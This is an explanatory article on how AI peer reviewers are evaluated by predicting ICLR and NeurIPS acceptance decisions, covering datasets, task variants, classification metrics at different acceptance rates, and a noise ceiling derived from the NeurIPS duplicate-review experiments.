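# Can AI systems reliably predict peer-review decisions? How acceptance prediction is tested and where the tests mislead

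## What is acceptance prediction, and why are AI reviewers tested on it?

Acceptance prediction means guessing whether a scientific venue accepted or rejected a paper, usually from the paper alone. The venues are mostly the large yearly conferences in machine learning, a field where conference papers count for more than journal articles. Researchers use the task to test AI reviewers, which are programs, now nearly always large language models, that read a manuscript and judge it. Written reviews are hard to grade because two experts may disagree about whether a criticism is fair, and having experts grade thousands of machine-written reviews would be expensive. Conference decisions are easier to check against because each is a single word, and tens of thousands of them are on the web. Researchers hope that a program whose verdicts match those decisions also judges papers roughly as human reviewers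 do.

### From submission to decision

Nearly all of these tests draw on the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to ICLR's guidelines for authors, papers for the current cycle were due on September 16, 2026. The main text could fill nine pages and had to be anonymous. ICLR scheduled the reviews for release on October 29. Authors then had two weeks to answer them in public (the rebuttal) and to upload a revised paper, with a tenth page for new results. Reviewers conferred privately with the area chair, the researcher who oversees the paper's review, until December 2. Decisions are due on December 9, and authors of accepted papers upload a final file in February.

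Each paper at ICLR 2026 should have four reviewers, according to the conference's guide for senior area chairs. The system assigns three, and the area chair must add a fourth by hand. Each reviewer gives an overall rating, which in 2026 had to be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 marginally above it, so there is no neutral option. The area chair weighs the reviews, the rebuttal and the discussion, and writes a meta-review, a summary that explains the recommended decision. A senior area chair, who oversees about fifteen area chairs, then checks that they all apply the same standard. The program chairs, who run the conference, help settle the hardest cases.

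Ratings can change during review. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings before and after the rebuttal. At ICLR 2025, 23% of ratings rose and about 1% fell. ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, and nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal dropped out of it afterwards.

Authors present most accepted papers as posters and a few as talks, called orals. *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics site Paper Copilot, lists 223 orals, 5,120 posters and 8,452 rejections. Prediction tests usually merge orals and posters into one accept class.

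Many papers never receive an accept-or-reject decision after review, because program chairs reject some at the desk for breaking the rules and authors withdraw others. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to the 2026 conference, 779 desk rejections and 5,042 withdrawals. It accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408. The official acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions; among papers that received a decision, the rate was 39%. Researchers who build a test therefore have to decide how to count withdrawn papers. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) counts a paper as rejected if its authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews, which by Wen's figures covers almost all of the 2,956 withdrawals at ICLR 2025. Other researchers leave withdrawn papers out.

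The 2026 cycle was also disrupted halfway through, when someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR reset all ratings to their pre-rebuttal values, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The program chairs found that acceptance followed the reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

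A paper can thus have three versions: the original submission, the revision made during the rebuttal, and the camera-ready version, which only accepted papers have and which includes the authors' names. The versions available to the public vary by year. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, checked ICLR's record and found all three for 2020 to 2023. For accepted papers from 2024, they found only the camera-ready version, so a system could identify accepted papers by the presence of names if the rejected papers are still anonymous. They used the revised version and excluded 2024. But authors have already responded to reviewers in that version, sometimes in colored text, so a system that reads it is not predicting the decision from what the reviewers first saw.

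### Why the tests use ICLR

ICLR runs its reviewing through OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews, replies and decisions. Rejected papers and papers withdrawn after the deadline stay there with their reviews, and authors cannot delete them. Kargaran and colleagues call ICLR one of the few venues that publish the whole process, which lets researchers avoid the survivorship bias of studying only accepted papers. The archive is also large. For *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) assembled 28,358 submissions from 2017 to 2025, with the yearly count growing from 490 to 8,629.

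ICLR's two closest peers publish far fewer of their reviews. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, releases the reviews of accepted papers but publishes those of rejected papers only if their authors opt in. NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, has the same rule and gives authors two weeks to decide. Few authors opt in. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* shows 12,107 submissions and 3,260 acceptances, but only 162 rejected papers.

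Researchers who want to study another venue must either use papers released by consent or guess which papers were rejected. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) studied 984 papers from the reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where authors and reviewers had consented to release. About a third of the papers had been rejected. These were much shorter than the accepted papers and had an average of 1.1 public reviews, compared with 2.0 for accepted papers. Rejected papers released by consent may not resemble rejected papers in general. The other method is to find papers on the preprint server arXiv that use a conference's template but never appear in its proceedings, and label them as rejected. Konan and colleagues built a set of 83,656 papers this way, half of them accepted, and they treat its reject labels as weak.

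### Three tasks under one name

Konan and colleagues write *x* for the paper and *z* for the decision, with *z* = 1 for accept and *z* = 0 for reject. A predictor takes *x* and returns a label, which is its prediction of *z*, and usually also a score that should be higher for papers more likely to be accepted. If the score is above a threshold, the label is accept; otherwise it is reject.

Scores come in two sorts. A rating from 1 to 10 puts papers in order, but a 7 does not mean a 70% chance. A probability does make such a claim. Konan and colleagues get theirs from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the two words it could answer with:

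*p* = P(Accept) / (P(Accept) + P(Reject))

If the model gives "Accept" a probability of 0.60 and "Reject" 0.20, then *p* is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Researchers have to check separately whether three in four such papers are actually accepted.

Published results under the heading of acceptance prediction come from three different tasks, and it is easy to mix them up.

Predicting the decision from the paper alone, the task just described, is the hardest version because the system isn't given the reviews, rebuttal, revised ratings or meta-review that come between submission and decision. Konan and colleagues' best model correctly labels 68% of ICLR papers in a test set where half were accepted.

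Predicting decisions from human reviews is far easier, because the reviewers have already judged the paper. Wen trained models on ICLR papers from 2022 to 2024 and tested them on papers from 2025. Models given only the ratings reached 91% accuracy, and simply accepting every paper with an average rating above 5.8 reached 90.65%. The best language model given only the review text reached 81%. Wen attributes the gap to politeness, since even reviews of rejected papers contain more positive words than negative ones. These figures describe how area chairs use ratings and provide little evidence about whether a machine can judge research. The 91% also can't be compared directly with the 68%, because about 32% of Wen's 2025 papers were accepted, so a program that rejected everything would score 68% on them but 50% on the balanced set.

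In the third task, the system writes a review, and its rating is treated as a verdict. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) gave three models the same prompt, which tells them to act as an ICLR 2026 reviewer, lists the steps to follow and asks for a rating on the official scale. Turning such a rating into a decision requires a cutoff, such as 6. A model that rates generously would then accept almost every paper, even if it ranks them well. Some studies don't convert ratings into decisions. Hatzel and colleagues, for example, compare the model's overall score with the human scores and do not predict decisions, because they argue that nobody can do so perfectly. A close match with the human scores shows agreement with individual reviewers, who often disagree with one another, and a committee may still decide differently.

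### From PeerRead to language-model reviewers

The task took its present form in 2018, before large language models. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, released 14,784 papers with decisions and 10,770 reviews, the first public collection of its kind. They defined the task as estimating the probability that a given paper is accepted, P(accept = True | paper). Rejected papers were already scarce. All 2,420 papers from NeurIPS (then called NIPS) had been accepted, and ICLR 2017 supplied only 427 papers in total. Four fifths of the collection came from arXiv, where Kang and colleagues labeled a paper "probably rejected" if it was posted within a month of a major deadline, in a fitting subject category, and no target venue had accepted it. They checked this method on 364 papers whose authors had noted an acceptance in the comments and found one wrongly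 marked as rejected, but the check could not identify papers that had never been submitted.

Their simple classifiers used word statistics and 22 hand-made features, such as the length of the title and whether the abstract contained "deep" or "neural". On ICLR 2017 papers, the best one reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for rejecting every paper.

Later work tried to predict decisions using the sentiment of the reviews, neural networks for longer texts, and even the look of the pages. Language models then became able to read a whole paper and write a review of it. Since 2024, researchers have used acceptance prediction to grade these AI reviewers, including the one inside The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers on its own.

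Four kinds of system now take the test, and Konan and colleagues ran examples of each on the same papers.

The simplest method is to prompt a general model. Konan and colleagues asked versions of GPT and Gemini, which they had not trained on past outcomes, for a rating from 1 to 10 and a decision. Reviewers and authors do something similar when they paste a paper into a chatbot.

Other developers train a model on human reviews. DeepReview, from 2025, was trained on ICLR material up to the 2024 conference. It simulates four reviewers, checks their claims, then writes a meta-review and makes a decision, so readers get reasons as well as a decision.

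Konan and colleagues trained their own system, PaperScorer, on papers paired only with their decisions. They used open models of the Qwen family, most with 7 billion parameters. One version takes the extracted text as input, and another takes images of the pages, with figures and layout intact. The output is one word with a probability, and any reasons have to be generated afterwards.

Finally, agents decide for themselves what to look at. In the same study, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code each received a folder with a paper's text and page images, had no internet access, and wrote a verdict to a file. Other systems, such as MARG and ScholarPeer, use teams of agents, dividing the reviewing among several copies of a model.

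### What a good score is used to justify

Conferences are short of reviewers. ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people. Kang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that good predictions could reduce the number of reviewers that some papers need. This kind of triage, in which a program picks out the clear cases and people spend their time on the rest, works only if the program is right about the cases it marks as clear. Average accuracy over all papers does not measure that.

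AI reviewers are also used for feedback, where the verdict matters less because an author who runs a draft past a model before submitting wants to know what to fix. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI-26, added one AI-generated review to the two human ones in its first phase. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, the AI review contains no ratings or recommendations, so a test of acceptance prediction could not score it.

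Automated research relies most heavily on the verdict itself. Systems such as The AI Scientist can produce more ideas and papers than anyone will read, and a reviewer model helps choose which ones go forward. Konan and colleagues warn that a reviewer model that is consistently biased toward acceptance, or overconfident, can shape which lines of research such a system pursues. They also added PaperScorer's acceptance score to a literature search engine, which improved the share of the correct papers found in the first ten results by 8.7%.

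## What do accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1 show when most papers are rejected?

Selective conferences reject most submissions, so a program can match most of their decisions without reading any papers. If a conference accepts 300 of 1,000 submissions, a program that rejects every paper has an accuracy of 70%. A program that reads the papers and finds more than two thirds of the accepted ones can have lower accuracy. Which program scores higher depends on the metric and, for some metrics, on how many accepted papers the researchers put in the test.

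### The four cells of the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts the four combinations of a program's verdict (accept or reject) and the conference's decision. The matrix below is for a program that correctly labels 69% of accepted papers and 67% of rejected papers, the rounded figures Konan and colleagues measured for their best model on ICLR papers.

| | Conference accepted (300) | Conference rejected (700) |
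|---|---|---|
| Program accepts (438) | 207 true accepts (TA) | 231 false accepts (FA) |
| Program rejects (562) | 93 false rejects (FR) | 469 true rejects (TR) |

"False" means only that the program and the conference disagreed. The conference may have been the one that was wrong.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the decisions:

accuracy = (TA + TR) / (TA + FA + TR + FR) = 676 / 1,000 = 67.6%

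This is 2.4 points worse than rejecting everything, and real systems also struggle to beat that baseline. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on the abstracts of 8,655 ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn before the decision. ICLR had rejected 57.2% of them, so a program that always rejects would be 57.2% accurate. Only one of the reviewing methods tested beat that, by 0.3 points. Readers therefore need to know what share of the papers a venue rejected to interpret an accuracy figure.

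Recall is accuracy within one class:

accept recall = TA / (TA + FR) = 207 / 300 = 69%

reject recall = TR / (TR + FA) = 469 / 700 = 67%

Medical researchers call accept recall sensitivity and reject recall specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 68%. A program that always rejects has a reject recall of 100% and an accept recall of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

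Precision is the share of the program's accept calls, or of its reject calls, that are right:

accept precision = TA / (TA + FA) = 207 / 438 = 47%

reject precision = TR / (TR + FR) = 469 / 562 = 83%

The program finds most of the accepted papers, but more than half of its acceptance predictions are wrong. It wrongly predicts acceptance for a third of the rejected papers. Because so many papers are rejected, that third (231) is more than the number of accepted papers it finds (207).

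F1 combines precision and recall for one class. It is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

accept F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TA / (2TA + FA + FR) = 414 / 738 = 0.56

True rejects do not appear in this formula. F1 for the reject class uses TR in place of TA and is 0.74, so "F1" could refer to either number if an article doesn't name the class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, here 0.65.

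For the program that always rejects, accept F1 is 0, reject F1 is 0.82 and macro-F1 is 0.41. That is too low a baseline, because a program that ignores the papers and accepts 30% of them at random has an expected accept F1 of 0.30 and reject F1 of 0.70, for a macro-F1 of 0.50. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that 0.50 is the highest macro-F1 that guessing can achieve with two classes, and only when the share of papers guessed as accepted equals the real acceptance rate.

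Opitz also found a second metric in use under the name macro-F1. It averages the two precisions, averages the two recalls, and takes the harmonic mean of those averages. In the example it gives 0.67 instead of 0.65, but the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Readers often can't tell which version a paper reports. Of 42 overview papers from language-processing competitions that Opitz checked, fewer than a quarter printed a formula for their metric.

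Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is the expected accuracy of a program that makes the same number of accept calls at random. In the example, chance is 0.30 × 0.438 + 0.70 × 0.562, or 0.525, and kappa is 0.32. A program that always rejects has a kappa of zero.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, uses the program's scores and needs no verdicts. Take every possible pair of one accepted and one rejected paper. AUC is the share of pairs in which the accepted paper has the higher score, with ties counting half:

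AUC = P(accepted scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Suppose two accepted papers score 7 and 5, and three rejected papers score 6, 4 and 3. There are six ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one, and the accepted paper scores higher in all of them except 5 against 6, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots accept recall against the share of rejected papers that the program accepts as the threshold is lowered. The area under it is the same 0.83. If every paper gets the same score, every pair is a tie and AUC is 0.5.

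Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, computed AUC for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and at least one review that a detector had labeled AI-generated. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710, so in a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. AUC needs no cutoff, which helped because AI scores were generally higher than human ones.

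### Metrics can disagree about which program is better

In the test by Konan and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code had an accept recall of 38% and a reject recall of 85%. The table applies those recalls to the 1,000 submissions and compares the results with those of the program from the confusion matrix and the program that always rejects.

| | Always rejects | Recalls 38% / 85% | Recalls 69% / 67% |
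|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 70.9% | 67.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Accept precision | none | 52% | 47% |
| Accept F1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The program with recalls of 69% and 67% ranks last of the three by accuracy but first by balanced accuracy and both F1 scores. The agent gets its accuracy by predicting rejection for most papers, which is usually right when 70% of them were rejected, but it misses 186 of the 300 accepted papers.

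Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers should choose AI judges by balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, two judges assess 1,000 items, of which 8.3% belong to the class the judges are looking for. The first judge finds 76% of those items and correctly rules out 85% of the others. The second finds 57% and rules out 92%. Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 are all higher for the second judge, but balanced accuracy is higher for the first (0.81 versus 0.75). In 100,000 simulated comparisons among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

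The best judge in that simulation was the one that most reliably ranked five models by how often they showed some behavior, a task where errors on both classes matter. Conference organizers who mind wrongly rejecting a paper far more than wrongly accepting one would define the best judge differently. Opitz declines to name a single best metric and suggests reporting accuracy alongside average recall, because accuracy describes the test at hand and average recall is less tied to it.

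### The same program at four acceptance rates

In the next table, the recalls stay at 69% and 67%, and only the share of accepted papers in the test changes, so the program is equally good at telling accepted from rejected papers in every column.

| Acceptance rate | 25% | 30% | 39% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy of always rejecting | 75% | 70% | 61% | 50% |
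| Balanced accuracy | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Accept precision | 41% | 47% | 57% | 68% |
| Reject precision | 87% | 83% | 77% | 68% |
| Accept F1 | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.626 | 0.683 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.671 | 0.680 |

Accept F1 rises by a third from the first column to the last. The reason is visible once the formula is written in terms of the recalls and the acceptance rate π:

accept F1 = 2 × accept recall / (1 + accept recall + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 − reject recall))

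The fraction (1 − π) / π is the number of rejected papers for each accepted one. It is 3 at an acceptance rate of 25% and 1 at 50%, so false accepts count three times as much in the first test as in the last. Accuracy barely changes here only because the two recalls are nearly equal. For the agent with recalls of 38% and 85%, accuracy falls from 73% at an acceptance rate of 25% to 61.5% at 50%.

F1 scores from sets with different acceptance rates therefore cannot be compared. A program that accepts everything has an accept F1 of 0.67 on a test where half the papers were accepted, which is higher than the 0.56 of the far more useful program at 30%. Claims that an AI reviewer beats humans on F1 need the same caution if the two scores come from different sets of papers. Macro-F1 changes less in this example, but it has the same weakness because the accept and reject F1 scores it averages both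 depend on precision.

If two studies report both recalls, their precision and F1 can be recalculated at the same acceptance rate, say 30%, and compared. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposed calculating precision-based metrics at a fixed reference rate, whatever the rate in the test set. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the version for F1, which amounts to replacing π in the formula above with the reference rate. Balanced accuracy and AUC don't need this adjustment because they are calculated from rates within each class. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) recommends AUC for this reason.

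### Researchers choose the acceptance rate

Leaving withdrawn papers out of a test raises its acceptance rate. For ICLR 2026, the rate is 39% among papers that received a decision and 27% among all submissions, so always predicting rejection would be 61% accurate on the smaller set and 73% on the larger one.

The two sets also differ in difficulty, because authors mostly withdraw papers with poor reviews. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, counted withdrawals by first-round score. At ICLR 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the papers in the lowest-scoring tenth and 0.5% of those in the highest. About 84% of all withdrawn papers came from the bottom half. The conference accepted 32.2% of all rated papers, or 43.0% of those not withdrawn. Counting withdrawn papers as rejections therefore adds many weak papers to the reject class. If a program recognizes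 weak papers easily, this will also raise its reject recall, and adjusting for the acceptance rate alone can't correct for that.

Even the meaning of "reject" can vary. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* first labeled a paper as rejected if its average reviewer score was below 6, which made 59.5% of the papers rejects. These labels differed from ICLR's actual decisions on about 12% of papers.

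Other researchers choose the acceptance rate deliberately. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* uses 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers, so two thirds of its test set is accepted. That suits its purpose, which is to compare ratings across the three groups, but predicting acceptance for every paper would give 67% accuracy and an accept F1 of 0.80.

### Balanced tests and the way back to real rates

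Many researchers use equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of whether writing style sways AI reviewers, uses 252 of each from ICLR 2026. Konan and colleagues balance their test sets so that a program gains nothing by rejecting most papers. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when a test set has as many accepted papers as rejected ones.

A balanced test has drawbacks too. Accept precision looks much better than it would at a real conference, as the table of acceptance rates shows. The prompt can also give an acceptance rate that doesn't match the test. In one prompt, Konan and colleagues told their Qwen models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, although half the papers in the test were accepted. A model that accepted exactly 30% of the test papers could be at most 80% accurate, even if it ranked them perfectly.

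Converting balanced results to a real acceptance rate takes only the two recalls:

accuracy at rate π = π × accept recall + (1 − π) × reject recall

accept precision at rate π = π × accept recall / (π × accept recall + (1 − π) × (1 − reject recall))

The conversion assumes that the program would have the same recalls on a real conference's papers. Konan and colleagues checked this by testing four models on sets with natural acceptance rates. The columns below give the accuracy they calculated from the balanced test and the accuracy they measured on those sets.

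| Papers and model | Balanced test | Calculated for natural rate | Measured at natural rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, page images | 68.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| ICLR, text | 66.0% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| arXiv, page images | 73.4% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| arXiv, text | 71.3% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

The calculation was accurate to about three points, but it overestimated performance for both ICLR models. Chance may explain some of the overestimate, because random variation alone can shift an accuracy figure by about two points in either direction on the balanced ICLR test of 1,670 papers.

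Konan and colleagues also measured precision at the natural rate. For the model that reads page images, 47% of accept predictions and 82% of reject predictions on ICLR papers were correct. The formulas give 49% and 83%, again slightly too high. ICLR had accepted 31.3% of the papers in this set, so always predicting rejection would have been 68.7% accurate. The strongest ICLR model in the study was less accurate, at 65.6%.

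The 47% also depends on which papers count as submissions. An acceptance rate of 31.3% is close to ICLR's rate when withdrawn papers are included. Among 2026 papers that received a decision, the rate was 39%. At that rate, with the same recalls, about 57% of accept predictions would be correct.

Probabilities need a similar adjustment. A model trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers may give a paper a 75% chance of acceptance, which is odds of 3 to 1. Adapting this to a conference that accepts 30% of papers means multiplying the odds by 30/70, which gives about 1.29 to 1, or a 56% chance. Konan and colleagues tested this correction by sorting papers into ten bins by predicted chance and comparing each bin's average prediction with the share that ICLR had accepted. The average gap, weighted by the number of papers in each bin, is called the expected calibration error. The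 correction reduced it from 0.127 to 0.023 for the page-image model.

Another common score for probabilities, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. Lower scores are better. *Style over Substance?* lists 0.250 as the result of giving every paper the same chance, which is correct for its balanced set. At a conference that accepts 30%, giving every paper a 30% chance would score 0.21. A Brier score of 0.22 would therefore be better than giving every paper the same chance on the balanced set, but worse at the conference.

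### Which number to ask for

Precision at the venue's real acceptance rate shows how far an author can trust an AI reviewer's verdict on a draft. In the 1,000-paper example, a typical paper has a 30% chance of acceptance. An accept verdict raises that chance to 47% and a reject verdict lowers it to 17%, so both are informative but leave the outcome far from certain.

Program chairs considering whether to let software reject papers without human review should look at accept recall first. An accept recall of 69% means that the software would reject 93 of the 300 papers the conference would have accepted. A reject precision of 83% is less reassuring than it may sound, because rejecting every paper already achieves 70%.

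AUC is the better guide when people will read all the papers anyway and only need an order to read them in, because it doesn't depend on accept-or-reject verdicts. But it gives equal weight to every pair, including pairs in which neither paper is near the top. A reader with time for only 50 papers would learn more from the share of accepted papers among the 50 ranked highest.

Opitz advises reporting recall for each class when comparing systems that different groups tested on different papers. Readers can then calculate a system's precision for a new conference from these recalls, the expected acceptance rate and the share of papers the system accepts there. Old precision figures can't be used to calculate recalls for a new set of papers.

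A developer of automated research may want to use an AI reviewer to compare two batches of papers, for instance from two versions of a system. Collot and colleagues show that the judge shrinks the true difference by a fixed factor, known as Youden's J:

J = accept recall + reject recall − 1

If a program's recall is 69% for accepted papers and 67% for rejected ones, J (the sum of the two recalls minus 1) is 0.36. Suppose 30% of one batch and 40% of another deserve acceptance by the conference's standard. The program will accept 43.8% of the first and 47.4% of the second. The ten-point difference shrinks to 3.6 points, so the developer needs far more papers to detect it, and neither acceptance rate is a reliable estimate of the share of papers that deserve acceptance.

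## How predictable are the decisions, and how well do human reviewers predict them?

If a conference would have decided differently with other reviewers, no program can match all of its decisions. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from NeurIPS, whose organizers twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The results give a rough upper limit on any predictor's accuracy. They also show how well people do at the same task, although published human baselines measure several different things.

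### The two NeurIPS experiments

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees at random, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each committee reviewed the selected papers independently, and authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each. The conference accepted a paper if either committee chose to accept it. Four of the 170 papers dropped out during the experiment.

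The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they duplicated a random 10% of papers and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The papers' authors knew about the duplicates, but the committees did not. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

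| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after the first reviews | – | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 25.9% of papers in 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence report 25.0%, but 43 of 166 is 25.9%) and on 23.0% in 2021. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 2021 committees disagreed about a third less often than that, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35.

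Acceptances were much less stable than rejections. In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, but accepted only 14.9% of the papers the other rejected. In 2014 the shares were about 49% and 17.5%. Accounts of the 2014 experiment also include the figure 50.6%, but there it is the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers, which are also hard for models to predict. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper could have been accepted or rejected. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair sided with the other committee. For 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

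The two committees agreed less at the higher standard used to select papers for talks or spotlights. One recommended 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the individual scores. They modeled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum:

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the quality that all the paper's reviewers see, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *e* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. After correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that the other reviewers did not share. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. In the real experiment the second committee accepted only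 half, but so few papers were accepted that the difference could be due to chance.

### Why both 77% and 73% appear as human agreement

Papers that cite the 2021 experiment give human agreement as either 77% or 73%, depending on whether they count withdrawn papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of all 882 papers, or 23.0%, which gives 77.0% agreement. That total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which count as agreements although neither committee made a final decision on them. Beygelzimer and colleagues kept them in because authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews. Without them, the total falls to 764 papers, disagreement rises to 26.6%, and agreement falls to 73.4%.

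The 77% figure is the closer match for tests that count withdrawn papers as rejections, and the 73% figure is closer for tests that leave them out.

In both cases, a program that predicted rejection for every paper would have matched a committee's decision slightly more often than the other committee did. The committees accepted 22.7% of the 882 papers and 26.2% of the 764, so the program would have matched 77.3% and 73.8% of a committee's decisions, respectively.

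Balanced accuracy is more informative here. With one committee's decisions as the truth and the other's as predictions, accept recall on the 764 decided papers is 49% and reject recall is 82%, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. Counting withdrawn papers as rejections raises it to 67%, and the 2014 counts give 66.5%.

Konan and colleagues' best model reached 68% accuracy on a balanced set of ICLR papers, which is in the same range as a second committee's accuracy. The comparison is loose because the papers came from different conferences and years. The NeurIPS committees also aimed to accept only about a quarter of submissions. With a higher target, a committee would have accepted more of the papers the other one accepted, and its balanced accuracy might have been higher.

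### Deriving a noise ceiling

Konan and colleagues used the 2021 experiment to estimate the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any predictor could reach. They assumed that each paper has its own probability of acceptance, *p*, and that each committee independently accepts it with that probability. The probability that two committees disagree is then 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% for a strong paper with *p* = 0.9 and 50% for a paper with *p* = 0.5.

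The average of *p* over all papers must equal the acceptance rate, and the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) must equal the disagreement rate. Konan and colleagues take these to be 0.26 and 0.23:

E[*p*] = 0.26

E[2*p*(1 − *p*)] = 0.23

Expanding the second line gives the average of *p*², and from it the variance of *p*:

E[*p*²] = 0.26 − 0.23 / 2 = 0.145

Var(*p*) = 0.145 − 0.26² ≈ 0.077

They then assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and its variance is mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1). Only one pair of parameters fits both numbers:

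α ≈ 0.39, β ≈ 1.10

Under this curve, most papers have a low chance of acceptance and a minority have a high one. About two in five accepted papers had less than a 50% chance, which is why a second committee rejects so many of the papers the first one accepted.

The best possible predictor would know every paper's *p* and predict acceptance whenever *p* is above 0.5. It would be right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, and the average over the curve is

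E[max(*p*, 1 − *p*)] ≈ 83.3%

Accepted papers are more common in a balanced set than at the conference, so the best predictor should lower its cutoff for predicting acceptance to *p* = 0.26, the average chance of acceptance at the conference. It would then label about 83% of accepted papers and 78% of rejected papers correctly, for an accuracy of 80.2%.

The ceiling on prediction accuracy is higher than the agreement between committees because the ideal predictor adds no noise. For a paper with a 30% chance of acceptance (*p* = 0.3), it always predicts rejection and is right 70% of the time. A second committee would sometimes accept the paper and match the first only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). A program can therefore agree with a committee more often than another committee does by being more consistent, even if it judges research no better.

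### How firm is the ceiling?

Konan and colleagues call 80.2% a soft reference point. One problem is that the two inputs describe different sets of papers. The 23% disagreement rate is for all 882 papers, which had an acceptance rate of 22.7%. An acceptance rate of 26% fits the 764 decided papers, where disagreement was 26.6%. The mixed pair implies that a second committee would keep 56% of accepted papers, when it actually kept 49%. Repeating the derivation with matching pairs gives these ceilings:

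| Papers | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Ceiling at that rate | Ceiling on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs of Konan and colleagues | 26% | 23% | 83.3% | 80.2% |
| All 882 | 22.7% | 23.0% | 83.4% | 78.6% |
| The 764 decided | 26.2% | 26.6% | 80.6% | 76.4% |

For a balanced test without withdrawn papers, then, 76% is a better reference point than 80%.

The Beta curve is also an assumption. Two decisions per paper are enough to estimate the average and spread of *p*, but not the shape of its distribution. With 23% disagreement, the ceiling at the real acceptance rate could be anywhere from 77.0%, if 46% of papers had a 50% chance of acceptance and the outcome of the rest were certain, to 86.7%, if every paper had either a 13% or an 87% chance. With 26.6% disagreement, the range is about 73% to 84%.

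Sampling error adds a further two or three points in either direction, because the 95% interval for the 26.6% runs from 23.6% to 29.8%.

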